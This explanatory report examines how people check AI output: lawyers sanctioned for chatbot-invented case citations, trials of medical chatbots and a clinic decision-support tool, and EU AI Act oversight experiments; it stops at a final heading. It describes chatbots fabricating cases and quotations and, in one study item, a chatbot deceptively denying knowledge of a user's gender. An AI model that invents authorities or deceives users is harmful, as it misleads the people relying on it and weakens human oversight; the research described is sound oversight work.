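*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* began as a trademark dispute over toys in a federal court in New York. In June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for a defendant called Affable, asked the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Judge Failla went through his filings and explanations one by one in her ruling of February 2026.

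Feldman had given up his subscription to a major research service because of the cost. He knew that he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but said that he didn't have time to go. He said that he found cases through Google and then reviewed the brief with AI three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He suggested that these checks had introduced false citations, which he mistook for corrections. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

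Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases but found the rest of this account incoherent. The matter is therefore weak evidence about how well those products detect errors. It does show that a list of checks tells readers little unless they know what each one tests. If three independent checks each caught 80% of invented cases, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three, but fourteen remained in this brief. Either the rounds did not happen as Feldman described, or they did not test whether the cases existed. He had told another lawyer that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations.

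That lawyer, Joel MacMull, represented a different defendant on the same side of the case. Within two days of the filing, he had found at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. He sent Feldman the list and gave him a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked him to check the next draft, but MacMull refused and told the court.

Feldman's checking failed twice more after he had come under the judge's scrutiny. His written explanation attributed a passage to *Mata* that actually came from an article about the case on a law firm's website. Then, while waiting for a hearing on the matter, he submitted a reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He said that he had put his citations into a spreadsheet and downloaded the cases, except for this one, which he already had. The correct citation was in the opposing brief he was answering.

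Judge Failla struck Affable's motion and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. American law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do. In October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a simpler version of the same mistake in a Louisiana case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the result without reading it or repeating the clerk's check. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions.

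### A firm with a policy and several reviewers

Feldman worked alone, but Goldberg Segalla, the firm whose website carried the article about *Mata*, had about 440 lawyers and a written policy on AI, and it also filed an invented case. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority, which had lost a $24 million verdict in January 2025 to the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint. In March, the firm asked for a new trial in a motion that relied partly on *Mack v. Anderson*, supposedly an Illinois ruling that supported the Authority on the main dispute about evidence at the trial. The sanctions order of 5 December, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), sets out how the case got into the motion.

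The firm's policy was the first check to fail. From July 2023, it banned the use of AI without prior approval. Danielle Malaty, a partner, began using ChatGPT for work on the case on 6 January 2025, while the ban was in force. On 12 March, the firm replaced the ban with a rule that lawyers must review AI output meticulously. The firm filed the motion five days later. Neither policy required anyone to check that colleagues had complied.

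The next check was Malaty's, but she passed on her research without looking up the citations, knowing that other partners would review it. She knew that ChatGPT could "hallucinate" but said she hadn't realised that it could make up whole cases. She sent her drafts to one partner, Daniel Woods. Another partner, William O'Connell, who helped lead the firm's appeals group, was in charge of the team preparing the motion. Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, signed the motion after reading it for typos and for the facts of the trial. He told the court that nobody expected him to check more than 58 cases.

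None of them can have read *Mack v. Anderson*, because the case does not exist. Mason did not know that a machine had written any of the text, so his failure wasn't automation bias. He trusted his colleagues to have done the research, and Malaty trusted hers to review it. An extra reviewer improves the detection rate only by looking for errors that the others might miss, so if nobody looks up the cases, four reviewers will catch no more invented ones than one. Judge Thomas Cushing accepted that it might be implausible for the signer to check every case, but he thought any reasonable inquiry would have included reading a newly found, favourable decision on the central dispute.

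The families' lawyers looked for the case in May and could not find it. At a hearing on 17 July, Mason said three times that the problem was limited to one citation. By then, the firm had had 58 days to read the others. The families' lawyers read them and found 14 places where the motion cited real cases for statements those cases did not contain. They also found errors in two earlier motions, including a second nonexistent case. The firm attributed only the two invented cases to AI and did not explain the other errors, so some may be human mistakes.

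Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000, and he struck two sections from the motion. Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025) reports that he also refused a new trial. He did not fine Malaty, because the Illinois rule applies to whoever signs a document, and she had already lost her job.

### What each kind of error costs to find

Lexis plans to label suspect citations with four types of error, according to UNC Law Library. Some of these errors take far more work to find than others.

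| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | *Mack v. Anderson*, in the Chicago motion | Looking up the citation |
| An invented case has a real case's citation | "Himmelstein v. Comcast", in Feldman's reply brief, whose citation leads to a criminal appeal | Looking up the citation and comparing the names |
| A real case does not contain the quotation | *Thompson v. Gordon*, in the Chicago motion | Searching the text of the decision |
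| A real case did not decide what the brief claims | *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, cited as approving a reduction in damages that the court had refused to order | Reading and understanding the decision |

A clerk, or a program with a complete database, can do the first two checks in about a minute. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. The last check takes legal skill, because a decision may run to dozens of pages and discuss a rule only to reject it. The families' lawyer in Chicago spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors and preparing the request for sanctions, about two hours for each error he identified.

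Courts tend to treat the easier checks as the minimum. In another New York case, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a judge fined a lawyer 2,500 dollars for fabricated citations. He counted only cases that he could not find or whose citation led to something unrelated. He left out real cases on the right subject whose holdings the brief had completely mischaracterised, although he called those grossly misleading. This makes the finding clear, because nobody can defend a case that does not exist, whereas lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a real one decided. It also means that misstated holdings are less likely to lead to a penalty, and probably less likely to enter the database.

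### Chatbots and legal research tools

Legal research companies sell AI tools that search a database of real court decisions and use a language model to write an answer from the results. This should prevent most inventions of whole cases, but the model can still misdescribe a real one, an error that takes more work to catch. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one. The products have changed since the test, so these rates are a poor guide to the versions on sale in late 2026.

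Newer error rates can't be calculated from court records without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with each type of tool. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest specialised tools are more reliable, because most offenders used ordinary chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. However, ordinary chatbots also have far more users, so the data don't show which type has the higher error rate. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

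The entries show that lawyers who buy a legal product still need to check its output. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which belongs to Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with a tool from a trusted legal supplier. A firm choosing between tools could test each one on questions its lawyers have already researched, counting invented cases and misstated holdings separately. A tool that never invents a case may still get a third of the holdings wrong, and its users would have less reason to suspect it.

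### The signer answers for the brief

American courts have mostly applied a rule that long predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on. Feldman would therefore have broken the rule even if Failla had believed his whole story. Illinois has a similar rule, and its AI policy also makes people who represent themselves accountable.

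The rule is useful because it makes the signer responsible, even in a team like Mason's, where everyone else can blame a colleague. Cushing suggested that the lawyer who did or actively supervised the work should sign it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says that managers must also set clear policies on AI, and that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. The Chicago case shows that a policy achieves little unless the firm also assigns someone to look up and read the cited cases.

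Penalties may be too small to change behaviour. If reading 58 cases takes 15 minutes each and a lawyer's time is worth 400 dollars an hour, the check costs 5,800 dollars. The median financial penalty or fee award for American lawyers in the database is 3,000 dollars, and only those caught by a court face it. A lawyer who cared only about fines would skip the check. Most have stronger reasons to do it, including their reputation and their client's case, but Cushing wrote that earlier sanctions had not "stemmed the tide". Judges also often base the penalty on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court said that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Such leniency usefully encourages lawyers to admit errors, but it does less to encourage them to check citations before filing.

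### Whether disclosure would help

Some judges want lawyers to declare when they have used AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) lists such rules and stresses that the lawyer remains responsible for the final text. A declaration could help an overworked judge decide which briefs to check first. Labeling AI drafts might also help inside a firm. In the Chicago case, Mason said he had no reason to suspect an invented case. He might have looked up *Mack v. Anderson* if Malaty had marked her draft as ChatGPT's work.

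But the lawyers who most need checking are the least likely to comply. Malaty was already breaking a rule against using AI, and Feldman gave evasive answers about it even under oath. As more lawyers use AI, the label will also appear on too many briefs to help a judge choose which ones to check. It also would not flag holdings that a person misstated without using AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI and decided against it.

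A better rule would require filers to confirm that they checked their citations, rather than disclose whether they used AI. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This covers every citation error, whether a person or an AI made it. However, signing a filing already implied this assurance under the older rules, and a false assurance is easy to write. The lawyer in the $2,500 case swore that she had manually compared her citations with the original sources, which the judge called obviously false.

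Shay Elbaum's proposal, which also appears in Lawyer Ex Machina, would require anyone citing an unpublished decision to attach a copy. This would require more than a promise, and it would give the text to opponents who may not subscribe to a research service. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies that were all fake, so someone would still have to compare each copy with an official source.

For now, opposing lawyers do much of the checking, since they have the skill and a strong motive to find errors. In the October fee ruling, Failla rejected Feldman's argument that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, reasoning that courts increasingly depend on lawyers to report false citations. A fee award makes the person who skipped the checking pay for it. Relying on the opponent works less well when the opponent has no lawyer, and a court that cannot rely on either side has to check the citations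 itself. The judges in *Whiting*, another case of fake citations, had to verify every citation individually, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

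## Medical chatbots in the hands of patients

A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache usually lacks the training to tell good advice from bad, and can't check the answer as quickly as a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, so people might still expect them to help.

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested this in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Surveys that the paper cites suggest that one in six American adults already consult a chatbot about their health at least once a month.

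### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, life and medical history, and included some irrelevant details because real patients also have to work out what matters. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

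Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five levels of care and named the conditions they had considered. An answer on conditions counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' combined list. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 answers.

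The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on average, but people using them did so in at most 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means it did so in a little under half of cases. People with a chatbot chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time, and the control group did about as well. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

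The chatbots therefore made people worse at one task and no better at the other. Even so, participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes. Communication was only part of the problem. Llama 3 chose the wrong level of care about half the time even when given the full scenario, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed its advice would still often have chosen the wrong level of care.

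### Where the information was lost

When the models were given the full scenario, they named the right condition 95% of the time. It came up in about 69% of the conversations with participants and in no more than 34.5% of the participants' final answers, so the second drop was larger than the first.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

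Two participants given the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the participant told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail was in the scenario, and it is one of the main clues to a bleed. It seems unfair to blame a patient for leaving it out, since patients need doctors partly because they don't know which details matter.

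The models also introduced errors. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another, the model focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. One reply recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people are close to chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Two participants said they went along with the chatbot partly because it seemed confident or human. A few were more careful. One withheld some information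 to test the model's suggestions against later, and another redirected a conversation about kidney stones after the model misread the symptoms.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues compared these results with two cheaper ways of testing a medical chatbot. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions related to a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

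An exam question removes much of what patients found hard by giving the relevant symptoms in medical language and a short list of answers that includes the right one. The score measures how well a model handles a well-prepared case. This is useful for comparing models, but it gives little indication of how well a model would help a frightened person typing into a phone.

The second test used simulated patients instead of people. GPT-4o played the patient, read the scenario and asked another model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario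 than on another for choosing the level of care, people scored only about three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and human scores were unrelated.

The trial may understate how well patients do with chatbots. Participants were paid £2.25 and were not ill, so they may have made less effort than someone in pain, although they were also calmer. The data date from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with them, and higher exam scores alone would not show that patients get better results.

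### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it could judge how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of transport. Three of the researchers, all physicians, had set the right answers using published guidelines.

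On cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did well when urgency was moderate and badly when it was very low or very high. It was right for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who should see one within two days, but only 35% of those who could stay at home, mostly because it sent them to a doctor unnecessarily. For emergencies, it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

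That last figure, 52%, became the headline result, and doctors' organisations repeated it, for example in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It rests on only two cases, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and of the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it underrated the urgency in none of 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives a rate of 17%, but both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers happened to choose. A better reading is that the system recognised textbook emergencies and missed at least one in which the danger lay in how the patient was getting worse. One of its replies about the asthma attack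 mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but still advised against going straight to hospital.

More information did not reliably help. All five errors on ketoacidosis came when the patient supplied blood results. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, but in none of the 16 when the same patient added that his blood tests were normal. In borderline cases, other people's opinions raised the share of responses with a changed urgency recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%.

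The test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency from a single message. In ordinary use, it could ask a question first, or tell the patient to see a doctor tomorrow but go to hospital at once if breathing gets harder. The format may therefore have made it look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that they did not test such conditional advice, but argue that real users would supply messier information than their cases did. The Oxford transcripts support that argument. Without a test on actual users, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

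At the time, the product ran on GPT-5-mini, which is no longer current. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for somewhat newer models on questions about breathing and the lungs. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These rates are much lower than 52%, but the questions were different, so the comparison does not show how much the models have improved. Newer versions have since replaced these models too.

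### The same model behind a clinician

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, also powers AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of them, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. She heard the abnormal sound through her stethoscope, which a parent with a chatbot could not have done, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

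AI Consult runs in the background as the clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. This reverses the usual roles, since the clinician does the work and makes every decision while the model checks the work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians who used the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper also reports that the tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits and one treatment error every 14. The treatment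 figures imply that the raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

The result calls for caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are co-authors. The raters judged written notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes more than in the care. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. After eight days, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

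Access to the tool alone had little effect. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as those who could not, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%. An infant with low oxygen died that month after AI Consult had produced several red warnings, which the clinician may never have seen. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the group with access, while it stayed at 40% in the group without. A typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, or roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time per treatment error prevented, though that time also prevented other kinds of error.

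### A randomised trial of patients' health

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Several of the researchers work for Penda, but the Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

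Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for the groups' uneven spread across clinics and for differences between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, which left little room for improvement, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study of rare outcomes such as deaths would need more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool.

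An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4%. Because few of the warnings were bad, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act on good advice. This underreliance seems to have been much more common in this setting than following a bad suggestion.

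The Penda and Oxford studies differed in more than who used GPT-4o, so comparing them doesn't establish that the model is safe with clinicians and unsafe with patients. Penda gave the model Kenyan treatment guidelines and spent months adjusting when it should interrupt, while the Oxford participants had an ordinary chat window. Medical training also doesn't guarantee good use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than those without, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Other experiments have given physicians faulty AI advice to see whether they notice.

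Still, the Penda arrangement avoids both of the losses in the Oxford transcripts. A trained person examines the patient and records the findings, so the model usually gets the details that matter. The same person then judges the advice and has some idea of what a wrong answer looks like. Patients may not be able to recognize mistakes even after the visit. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). A chatbot company that measured the quality of its medical advice by user satisfaction could therefore be badly misled.

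### When the alternative is no advice

Many people cannot see a clinician at all, so for them it is irrelevant how a chatbot compares with a good doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* argues that AI could help close the gap between the care patients need and the care they get, but also asks whether AI's supporters are honest about how much work remains.

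The shortage is real, but it is only indirect evidence for giving patients chatbots. The Kenyan studies concern people who had already reached a clinic. They support giving tools to clinical officers, and the model costs only about four US cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Better decisions in clinics may therefore matter at least as much as advice for people outside them.

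The Oxford trial also cannot settle whether a chatbot is better than no advice at all, because its control group could read the NHS website. But people who can use a chatbot can usually use a search engine too, so fewer chatbot users lack all advice than lack a doctor. The case for chatbots is stronger for people who struggle to read medical pages or can't find any in their own language.

Whether a flawed chatbot helps these people depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose it sends 48 of every 100 people with an emergency to hospital, as ChatGPT Health did in its two hard cases, and everyone follows its advice. If only 30 would have gone on their own, 18 more people get treatment; if 70 would have gone, 22 fewer do. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to some people who lack other advice but not to others, then compare what happens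 to the two groups. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* mentions a small trial in Nigeria with a toll-free hotline, which might reach people who have a phone but no internet.

For people who do have a doctor, the AAFP article points to easier uses, such as summarising test results or preparing questions for an appointment. Mistakes in these tasks are less dangerous because the patient takes the result to the doctor, who can correct them.

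## The legal duty of human oversight, and experiments on people who check AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that mark students' work, rank job applicants or assess whether someone is creditworthy. The Act relies on people to notice these systems' mistakes, and several experiments published in 2026 tested whether people can do this well.

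### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that develop these systems. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to override or disregard any output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

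Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who can see that a score is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it probably lacks the authority the Act requires.

Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch, so in the arithmetic of delegation, the Act requires a checker but sets no minimum for d, the share of errors the checker catches. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites legal scholars who complain that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills it takes. The Act also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but it is easier to make them aware of the bias than to make them resist it.

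An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Green's objection

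In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. He argued that people cannot do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's advice, they follow bad advice, and they often make the decision worse when they overrule the algorithm.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would require the agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review and reject the agency's justification.

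One reply is that this evidence is a reason to improve oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues write that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of it and of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. A tired employee with a quota lacks at least one of these, and an employer can address that. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and wants institutions to check them too.

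Others would say that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A person refused a loan may want a human to hear the appeal and answer for the decision, even if that human is no more accurate than the machine. This seems right, but it doesn't support using oversight as a safety measure, which is how Article 14 describes it. If overseers miss most of the errors, those errors still take effect even though the applicant gets a hearing.

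### Giving the checker an assistant

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of the recent experiments, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The team recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Depending on the question, they judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or whether a claim about a culture was true.

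For every question, three people answered alone, three used one AI assistant and three used another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer. The first assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The second, Gemini 3 Flash, broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

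Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's suggestions. People did better with suggestions on the questions that the models got right, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

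The "wrong AI" here is Sonnet, the assistant, and 20.6% is how often people were still right on questions that Sonnet failed in a separate run. Nobody asked the participants to check Sonnet's work, so the figure is not a detection rate and cannot be used as d in the delegation formula.

The robot questions fit the formula much better because participants were judging plans they had not made themselves. Without help, the groups correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. The table applies the three rates to the earlier example, in which the error rate is 2%, each error loses $5,000 and each check costs $20.

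| Help given to the checkers | Unsafe plans caught | Expected loss from missed errors | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 10.30 | 30.30 |
| Sonnet's possible answers | 81.2% | 18.80 | 38.80 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 84.9% | 15.10 | 35.10 |

Sonnet's help raises the loss from missed errors by more than 80%. To break even, it would have to cut the 20-dollar cost of a check by 8.50 dollars, or prevent needless rejections worth about as much. It may well prevent some, since people judged safe plans more accurately with either assistant. But part of that improvement could be because people became more willing to approve everything.

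These rates are rough because only 11 people judged the robot questions without help, compared with 21 who used Sonnet and 43 who used Gemini. A few careful people could account for much of the difference. Shi and colleagues also ran the three conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random. On one set of factual questions, accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions was 26 points lower, but the assistant could not search the web there, and one that could might have reduced accuracy less.

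Still, the individual answers point to a problem with Sonnet's suggestions themselves. In one question, a chatbot told a user that people of "my demographic" were less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone called this deceptive. Sonnet's main suggestion was that the denial was true, and its alternative was the opposite. Two of the three people who saw both chose the wrong one. This was typical of the deception questions. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its options was right, people who picked from its options chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they presumably chose the argument that sounded better.

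### Teachers and an unfair mark

Marking is one of the Act's high-risk uses. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to one of four versions of a survey. Every teacher saw a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. In the harsh versions, four of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient versions, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The survey stated which answers were right, so teachers only had to add up the points.

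When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an algorithm. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The paper's headline figure is that the gap from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the plain averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The two estimates should be close in a large randomised experiment, so the smaller one may be more accurate.

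Teachers corrected the mark too little whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a colleague, and this matters more than the difference between the two groups. The original mark was three points too low, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up almost 1.5 points from the right answer. Most of the problem would therefore remain if teachers treated algorithms exactly as they treat each other. Similarly, partners at the Chicago law firm trusted a colleague's research without knowing that a chatbot had produced part of it. However, no group marked the exercise from scratch, so the experiment does not show how much of the teachers' error the wrong mark caused.

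Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. Their analysis attributes over half of the effect to the algorithm's perceived ability and responsibility. Yet in both versions, teachers rated the source less favourably when they thought it was an algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The distrust people report in a questionnaire is evidently a poor guide to what they do when they have a mark in front of them. The teachers who deferred most were younger, had more education and were more confident with technology, so a school that picked its overseers for their technical confidence could end up with people who are more likely to defer.

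Each teacher marked one imaginary student in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and nobody's grade was at stake. Teachers might be more careful with real pupils, but in a class of thirty they might also have less time for each one.

### A diagnostic system that gets worse

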